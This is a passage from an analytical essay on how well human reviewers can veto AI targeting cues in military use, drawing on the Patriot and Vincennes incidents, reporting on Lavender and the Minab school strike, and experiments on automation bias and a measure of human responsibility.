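Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 cues an hour with Maven. At that rate, even a conscientious reviewer should approve nearly everything. If a wrongful strike were ten times as bad as a wrongful veto, the same reviewer should refuse nearly everything, which no army that wanted to reach that rate would accept. Giving each cue a minute would take 17 reviewers.

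Real checks provide information less gradually than this. Comparing a new satellite image with an old one, or calling an observer on the ground, may take five minutes and provide nothing before then. A reviewer with four minutes would then be no better off than one with ten seconds.

If a reviewer won't rush, the default determines what happens to the cues they don't reach. Suppose 100 cues arrive in an hour and the reviewer takes a minute to examine each one, so 40 go unexamined. Under an approval veto, those 40 strikes don't happen, and about 28 real targets escape. Under an override veto, all 40 go ahead, including about 12 on false alarms, and the share of all false alarms that the reviewer catches falls from 58% to 35%.

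### Patriot and the Vincennes

Missile defence leaves time for only brief checks. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft and got no reply, probably because its transponder had failed. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

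Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, writes that Patriot crews trusted the automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. In the Tornado case, the wrong cue came from software whose criteria for an anti-radiation missile the board considered too broad. The board's findings suggest that the crew, who held the veto, had almost no evidence of their own with which to contradict the cue.

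On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready", but no order to fire. In his account, the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone approving the shot.

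A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but there were many friendly aircraft over Iraq. The task force estimated that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be deadly.

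Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes disregarded correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US Navy found that the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

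Crew members nevertheless told the captain that the plane was an F-14 fighter and was descending toward them. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship's large screens did not display altitude, so someone had to read it from a small screen and work out whether the plane was climbing. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might explain the false reports.

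The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles needed his authorisation, so doing nothing would have saved the passengers. But he had reason to fear doing nothing, because a year earlier 37 sailors had died on the USS Stark, whose crew did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most prominent recent dispute over review time concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The sources said this review mainly confirmed that the target was a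 man, and that the army had approved wide use of the software's lists after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The 20-second figure rests on the officers' testimony, and only the military has the logs needed to check it.

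Workload alone does not explain such a short check. At 20 seconds each, 50 targets take about 17 minutes, so an officer with an hour free could have spent more than three times as long on each. The same officer said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. If that is accurate, the check was short at least partly because of what his superiors expected of the review.

A longer look would also have achieved little if the only question was still whether the target was a man. That check catches a false alarm only when the software has marked a woman. Abraham's sources described other errors, such as marking a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone, and the check would have caught none of these.

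Some of the alleged harm did not result from misidentified targets. The officers said commanders permitted strikes on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Those deaths would have resulted from the order, so a reviewer who verified every name perfectly would not have prevented them. The military said it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

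Shereshevsky argues that producing targets at scale is dangerous even when every target is lawful. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that generates 50 a day. A team working eight-hour days, 2,000 hours a year, would have 20 hours for each target in the first case and less than ten minutes in the second. His figures are illustrative, but at such a rate an army could keep its review procedure unchanged on paper and lose nearly all of the time that made it useful.

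### The options a reviewer never sees

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the reporting on Lavender to illustrate what he calls the "triage trap". The software searches the imagery, filters out most options and displays the one it ranks highest. The commander can approve or refuse that option but can't compare it with the others. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives and give the machine's choice too much weight.

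The filter can hide competing explanations of the same object. Suppose software rates a building as 55% likely to be a headquarters, 35% likely to be a clinic and 10% likely to be an empty warehouse, but displays only a box labelled "headquarters". An officer who needs to be 91% sure, as in the earlier ten-to-one example, would refuse if the screen showed all three figures. Seeing only the label, the officer would have to think of the clinic unprompted.

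The software's ranking can also hide better targets. For example, the commander inside that headquarters might drive along an empty road every morning, but the software might rank a strike on the car lower because it would take longer to arrange. Vetoing the strike on the building would not show the operator the option of striking the car. A test of how often operators catch the software's errors would miss this problem, because the displayed target could be lawful and correctly identified.

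Talbert's evidence is mostly illustrative. In one training exercise, an AI monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. It gave that camera a low priority and promoted others. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and found him by his uneven walk, but nobody had a reason to look until another sensor suggested that he had left.

Human staff have always filtered options for commanders too, and tired analysts can omit the clinic from a shortlist as easily as software can. But a commander can ask an analyst what they left out. Whether software makes the problem worse therefore depends on whether it keeps the rejected options accessible and whether anyone has time to check them.

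### The school in Minab

US forces relied heavily on Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped them identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites Reuters as saying that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. If so, it also supported almost every mistaken strike, whatever the cause, so its involvement in one is weak evidence that it caused the mistake.

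On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead vary, but a UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The error began with old data about the building, which had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up and three public entrances opened. The Los Angeles Times found that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a summary in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data,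 according to people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation (New York Times, 2026).

Much less is certain about the human check. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally look over each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this target, because their evidence came from the same source as the target label. A separate process, target vetting, checks the intelligence itself, but it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

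Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human intelligence work. They thought the compound had come from a target list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators also found an over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. AI is the only cause in the headline, but the article also lists outdated intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

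EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This need not contradict Albergotti's sources, because software that ranks a stored list can recommend a site without detecting anything there. Such software will also repeat any mistake in the list. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy in recognising objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. That accuracy would not have mattered if Maven was ranking a stored list, because the building's location and label were already on file.

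It is also unclear whether any software gave a warning. Erfan writes that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not. But three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

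The two reports, which may concern different software, describe opposite failures. Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound were trusting the machine too much. Officials who dismissed a correct warning were more like the crew of the Vincennes, and a more attentive reviewer further down the chain might not have been able to overrule them.

The order for an extensive assault set the pace. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Erfan reports that Maven reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. If that one person had tried to check 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the assault, without sleeping, they would have had less than three minutes for each. Ten people sharing the work could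 have spent about 29 minutes on each target, which is probably enough to compare two satellite images or search for the name of a school.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians", while Central Command declined to comment. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

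Every account of the strike is therefore consistent with a human having approved it, and human approval did not stop the strike. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, put the responsibility on commanders, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

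The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unreleased on 23 October.

### Strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

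One strike can't show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. In November 2026, Shabibi attempted a broader comparison of US strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

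| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 is small enough to be chance, since it is based on roughly 9 strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

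The rules had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the greater harm in each. Maven might also have contributed by finding more targets, in which case more civilians would have died even if every detection was accurate.

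Shabibi's conclusion is more cautious than the title of his Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven's advocates claim it reduced harm, but he found no evidence of this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The same secrecy hides how the human check worked, including how often analysts rejected Maven's detections and what else they consulted.

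US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which carried out the strikes, had earlier disputed the civilian toll. Its *U.S. Africa Command Statement on Amnesty International Report* said that its assessments of 13 allegations had found no civilian casualties, and that it had intelligence unavailable to outside groups. A review ordered by its commander later found that there had been some. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists five civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed since 2007, but estimates the total at 91 to 167. If that estimate is roughly right, the military has recorded few of the errors that could have taught its analysts when to refuse a cue.

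## What helps people reject wrong cues?

A remedy can make operators reject more wrong cues by improving their ability to tell wrong cues from correct ones (d′) or by making them more suspicious of every cue. Greater suspicion also makes them reject more correct cues. If an experiment reports how often people rejected wrong cues and how often they rejected correct ones, we can calculate d′ and see which of the two happened.

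Research on human oversight has also begun to use signal detection theory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring an AI, where signs of an error must be visible in time and the person must be able to notice them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss a shift in how much evidence people require.

### Telling people how reliable the machine is

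Telling operators what share of cues are right should help them choose a better criterion. This matters most when the machine moves to a place where targets are scarcer. But the figure gives operators no new evidence about any particular object, so it cannot raise their d′.

Which reliability figure people are told also matters. Du and colleagues gave 60 students a simulated drone swarm to steer and an imperfect detector that called out "Danger" when it found a person in the drones' photos. They told each student either the detector's overall accuracy, its two predictive values (how often its alarms and its silences were right), or its hit and correct-rejection rates. When the weaker version of the detector stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time. Students who knew the predictive values trusted its silence without looking 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall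 accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates.

The choice of figure had no significant effect on how often students accepted a "Danger" alert without looking, or on how accurately they detected threats. Students checked alerts more than they needed to, partly because they found steering boring. So the right figure saved time, which they used to steer better, but it did not help them reject wrong alerts. In the friend-or-foe experiments, people who knew the aid's reliability did adjust their criterion more closely to it.

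Telling people how accurate an aid is can also make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* used a simulated cancer-screening task to compare people who knew their aid's accuracy with people who did not. Those who knew raised more false alarms when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, but knowing made no difference when it was right 83% of the time. People may have trusted the weaker aids more once they had an official-looking number, though false-alarm counts alone are not enough to confirm that.

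A warning about the aid's faults may work better than a number. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes an experiment with 40 people. Those told about the drawbacks of such aids raised fewer false alarms on wrong prompts than those told about the benefits. The two groups did equally well without an aid, so the warning had not made people more cautious in general. But it may have made them more suspicious of every prompt, including the correct ones.

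The European Union's AI Act relies on warnings of this sort, requiring providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the system's design and working conditions also cause the bias, and that awareness doesn't remove those causes. The main advantage of both warnings and reliability figures is that they take almost no time during an operation.

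### Explanations that persuade

An explanation should help a person see when the machine's reasoning is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave them advice based on photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also read its explanation, and some saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications.

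| What participants saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 41.9% | 30.2% | 0.31 |
| Separate conclusions as well | 35.8% | 25.3% | 0.30 |
| No explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| Explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 |

Each pair of rows averages over the other feature. The separate conclusions made people accept both right and wrong advice more often and left their d′ unchanged. Explanations improved overall accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because people accepted right advice more often. The small rise in d′ with explanations could be due to chance.

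In 1,000 recommendations, displaying the separate conclusions would lead people to accept about 37 more correct ones and 15 more wrong ones. That is a gain if accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as refusing a correct one. If it is ten times as bad, the display does about four times as much harm as good.

Participants seemed to treat agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof, and made no use of disagreement. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two agreed. In a targeting system, agreement between two independent sensors would be real evidence, so some of this extra trust might be justified. But an operator can't rely on agreement between two conclusions drawn from the same outdated file.

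Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, a note that points to a launch tube gives an analyst something to look for in the image, unlike a note that a vehicle "matches known patterns."

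More analysis does not necessarily help people reject wrong cues. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from an AI model. Adding a language model's analysis, all at once or in sequence, did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. In the Israeli strike experiments, more detail narrowed the gap between people's acceptance of intelligence from AI and from humans, but this does not show that their judgment improved.

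A more promising design gives the person evidence to weigh against each possible answer, instead of a recommendation to accept or refuse. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that people using such "hypothesis-driven" support required about as much evidence as they did without AI. This design avoids a shift toward acceptance, but it doesn't by itself raise d′. An operator with 3.6 seconds per cue also wouldn't have time to read the evidence.

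### Judging before seeing the cue

If people must commit to an answer before they see the machine's, they have to examine the evidence for themselves. This could raise d′ by making their errors less dependent on the machine's, but it could also just make them stick to their first answer even when the machine is right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants who saw the recommendation first copied it completely in 46.8% of their answers to the misleading items, compared with 25.8% for those who made their own judgment first. Both groups followed correct advice about equally often.

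Veterinary radiologists showed a different pattern in *Who Goes First?* (2022), where 11 saw an X-ray and the AI's findings together and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. The table counts disagreement with the AI as a rejection. Its radiology results cover the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

| Study and procedure | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d′ |
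|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, AI first | 53% | 34% | 0.50 |
| Yan, judgment first | 74% | 35% | 1.04 |
| *Who Goes First?*, AI at once | 62% | 4% | 2.06 |
| *Who Goes First?*, judgment first | 66% | 6% | 1.97 |

Judging before seeing the AI's answer doubled the trainee teachers' d′, but it seems only to have made the radiologists less willing to agree with the AI. Once the radiologists had made their own diagnoses, they changed only 70 of 10,560. With so few radiologists, a modest change in their d′ could have gone undetected.

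Yan's result is also somewhat uncertain, because the teachers who judged first could have been up to 12 percentage points worse at following right advice. Even then, their d′ would be about 0.75, still higher than the other group's. But the teachers had no way to learn how good the AI was, and nobody had to approve or refuse anything dangerous.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may no longer protect people once they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge mock criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged first, 66% got the case right before seeing the assessment and 43% did afterward. Among those who saw it from the start, 34% got the case right, but the difference between 43% and 34% could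 be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, apparently to avoid taking sides. A strike decision has no such middle option, so we don't know whether those 67 would have accepted or rejected the AI's assessment if they had to choose.

Other attempts to make people think first have also had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgments of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures most effective at reducing over-reliance also tended to frustrate people most.

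Keeping human and machine judgments separate improves overall accuracy but may not improve the veto. *Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer to fake videos, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice.

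This is because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often in disagreements, and it was right 77% of the time. They rejected 47% of its wrong answers and 29% of its right ones, while people who received advice rejected 80% and 66%. The tie-breakers were barely better at telling wrong answers from right ones (d′ of 0.48, against 0.43). In a strike procedure, such a tie-breaker could overrule the first person's veto.

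The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Having operators judge before seeing the AI's label also adds time, and it partly defeats the purpose of target cueing, because an operator can't judge a vehicle they haven't found. The software could show where an object is and hold back its label for a few seconds, but an override operator facing an incoming missile may not have that long.

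### Graded cues

A yes-or-no cue doesn't show how close the machine's score was to its cut-off. If the machine with 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms marked its higher-scoring cues "likely" and the rest "possible", the operator could use a different criterion for each. The table separates the two labels at the strict setting from the earlier example and shows the best results a veto-holder with d′ = 1.5 could achieve at equal stakes.

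| Cue | Correct cues | False alarms | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 150 | 24 | 32% | 2% |
| "Possible" | 30 | 56 | 88% | 37% |
| Both together | 180 | 80 | 71% | 8% |
| Single yes-or-no cue | 180 | 80 | 58% | 10% |

With graded cues, the operator catches more false alarms and refuses fewer real targets. The improvement comes from using information the machine already had, not from a better operator or sensor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

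People don't always gain this much in practice. Du and colleagues' review found that people generally trusted "warning" alerts more than less certain "caution" alerts, as they should. But in a sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, cited in the review, showing how likely each target was did not make people better at finding targets. The dot experiments also found no measurable benefit from showing how strong the aid's evidence was. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

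A confidence grade is useful only if it varies from one object to the next. *The message matters* compared cancer-detection prompts that used the word "likely" with prompts that used "present", and found no overall difference in false alarms. If every cue is called "likely", the operator can't use the word to decide which ones to doubt.

Grades can also help people divide their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. An analyst could similarly focus on the 86 "possible" cues, provided the "likely" ones still get some scrutiny.

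### Evidence the machine did not use

The most direct way to raise d′ is to give the operator a second source of information. If two sources make independent errors, then

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

An operator with d′ = 1.5 who gains a source with d′ = 2 reaches a combined d′ of 2.5 if the errors in the two sources are independent. In the earlier example, that increase raised the catch rate from 58% to 89% with no more wrongful vetoes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the combined d′ is only about 2.0, hardly better than the new source alone.

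The source's errors must also differ from the machine's, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes about human arbitration in eye screening.

Being able to check cues also makes people less likely to follow a fixed rule. Schuler and Yang cite a review by Bliss, which found that people who could not check alarms were much more likely to accept nearly all of them. They also cite four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which being able to check reduced the cry-wolf effect. These were laboratory tasks, and checking usually took seconds.

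Checking a cue with a drone pass or a call to an observer may take five minutes. Checking all 260 cues this way would take almost 22 hours of staff time. Checking only the 86 "possible" cues would take about seven hours, but 24 of the 80 false alarms would get no extra check.

### Training that includes failures

Training people on the machine's failures could lower their trust in every cue, or it could teach them what false cues look like. The analyst who recognises tanker lorries with a d′ of only 1 catches 38% of the false alarms they cause. If training raises that d′ to 2, the best catch rate is 72%, and the analyst refuses 8% of correct cues. An analyst who reached the same catch rate only by trusting every cue less would refuse 34% of correct cues.

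Wrong cues can mislead even experts if their training included only correct ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

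Skill at the task gives some protection against wrong cues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, but the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. There were only three readers at each level, so the contrast with the mammogram study may reflect the individuals. It may also reflect the difficulty of the scans.

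Experiencing a machine's failures doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to reject wrong cues. The 41 students in Schuler and Yang's study met both false alarms and misses, and received feedback after every trial. Over 100 trials, their threat-detection scores did not improve, and they accepted more and more alarms without checking. None of these studies compared people who had trained on failures with people who had not, so the case for failure training still rests mostly on reasoning about why it should work. The training takes place before an operation, so it adds no time during one.

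### Moving the machine's threshold

A stricter machine gives the operator fewer cues, and so more time for each. The table assumes the operator has 260 minutes for 1,000 objects, 200 of them targets. As before, d′ is 1.5 after one minute and grows with the square root of viewing time, and the stakes are equal.

| Machine setting | Time per cue | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Wrongful strikes | All mistakes, including uncued targets |
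|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 s | 73% | 28% | 53 | 112 |
| Middle | 60 s | 58% | 10% | 33 | 71 |
| Halfway to strict | 73 s | 52% | 5% | 22 | 64 |
| Strict | 89 s | 47% | 3% | 13 | 67 |

The catch rate is misleading here because it is highest at the lenient setting, which also produces the most wrongful strikes. At that setting, the machine gives the operator many more false alarms to catch. An army comparing thresholds should also count wrongful strikes and missed targets.

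Better human checking can fail to make up for a poorly set AI threshold. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. But the AI's threshold produced so many false positives that final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when both readers were human.

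The best setting also depends on how the operator will respond to it. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a one-second look at a picture and an aid's verdict, then let them accept a small penalty for three more seconds. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took the second look most often when they believed they were screening for cancer, and least often when they believed they were only sorting tissue. Operators may therefore check such an aid carefully when they think a mistake could be deadly, but very rarely when they treat its cues as routine.

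## How can a veto be tested, and what do weapons rules require?

An army can measure how much its operators' decisions depend on the machine, or it can give operators cues it knows are wrong and count how many they reject. The main American and international rules call for human judgment but don't require either test.

### How much of the decision comes from the person?

Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure is the share of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the machine's output is known:

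human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's action (strike or no strike), and Y is the machine's output (cue or no cue). H is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(X) is our uncertainty about the person's action before we know the machine's output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The human share is 0 if the output determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

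The easiest way to find the numerator is

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the combinations of output and action. Douer and Meyer give this formula in their paper on the weapon model, but their 2019 paper on the experiments misprints the last term as H(X).

Take the machine that examines 1,000 objects and gives 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms. At equal stakes, the best veto-holder with d′ = 1.5 vetoes about 64 of the 260 cues and approves about 196. The other 740 objects have no cue and no strike. These three groups give H(X,Y) = 1.037 bits, H(Y) = 0.827 and H(X) = 0.713, so

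human share = (1.037 − 0.827) ÷ 0.713 = 0.29

With the improved machine, which gives 8 false alarms, the same person should veto about one cue in 188, and the human share falls to 0.015.

In Douer and Meyer's own weapon example, targets also make up a fifth of all objects, but the operator can strike objects that the machine has not cued. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%. When the two are equally sensitive, it is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor observer's judgment. Douer and Meyer warn that operators may be included only to satisfy regulations.

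These figures assume that the operator knows the machine's abilities and decides optimally. They also leave out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so two operators with the same d′ get the same theoretical score even if one has ten minutes to decide and the other has half a second.

### What the experiments found

Douer and Meyer then measured the human share in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. They used a rectangle's length to judge whether an item was intact or defective, while a red or green square showed a machine's classification. Each student did 100 trials with each of two machines, and only the last 50 counted.

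| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Optimal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The measured shares were mostly close to the optimal ones. The large exception was the weaker students with the better machine, whose share was nearly four times the optimal one. They reached a combined d′ of 2.0, below the machine's 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the machine. Yet they would have passed a rule requiring a human share of at least 40%, which an ideal operator would have failed.

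In the second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1.0 used two machines with a d′ of 2.3. One machine's criterion suited the students' incentives, and the measured human share was 43%, close to the earlier result. The other machine's criterion was so lenient that it flagged 65% of intact items, and the human share rose to 85%. A developer could therefore raise the human share by choosing a criterion that gives operators a reason to ignore the machine.

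The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured shares closely, so asking operators to rate theirs might be an easy first check. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas operators who approve strikes often do not find out.

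### When the right human share is zero

A low score does not show that the operator did anything wrong. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory, where operators receive an alert when a milk tank is empty and ready to be flushed with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that if they relied on memory, they would be right 90% of the time about whether a tank was empty.

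Even when the operator thinks the tank still contains milk, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and a needless walk to check an empty one costs about 750. Obeying every alert is therefore the cheapest policy, and it makes the human share zero.

Douer and colleagues told five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the action was mostly correct. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, blamed the operator in the case. The researchers think people in such jobs may unjustly take the blame for trusting a machine they were right to trust.

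The result depends on how bad each mistake is, as well as on the machine's accuracy. By the factory's figures, an operator who suspects a false alert should check the tank if a wrong flush costs more than about 440 times as much as a needless check. A ruined tank of milk costs far less than that, but an army could reasonably decide that killing a family is more than 440 times as bad as delaying a strike by 15 minutes. The operator of an equally accurate targeting system would then have good reason to check.

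### Random vetoes also count as human influence

The main objection to the measure is that it compares the operator's action with the machine's output, not with the truth. An operator who vetoes cues at random therefore appears to have influence, because the machine's cue does not reveal what the operator will do.

The table applies the measure to the machine with 180 correct cues and 80 false alarms.

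| What the operator does | Human share | False alarms vetoed, of 80 | Correct cues vetoed, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes optimally with d′ = 1.5 | 0.29 | 47 | 18 |
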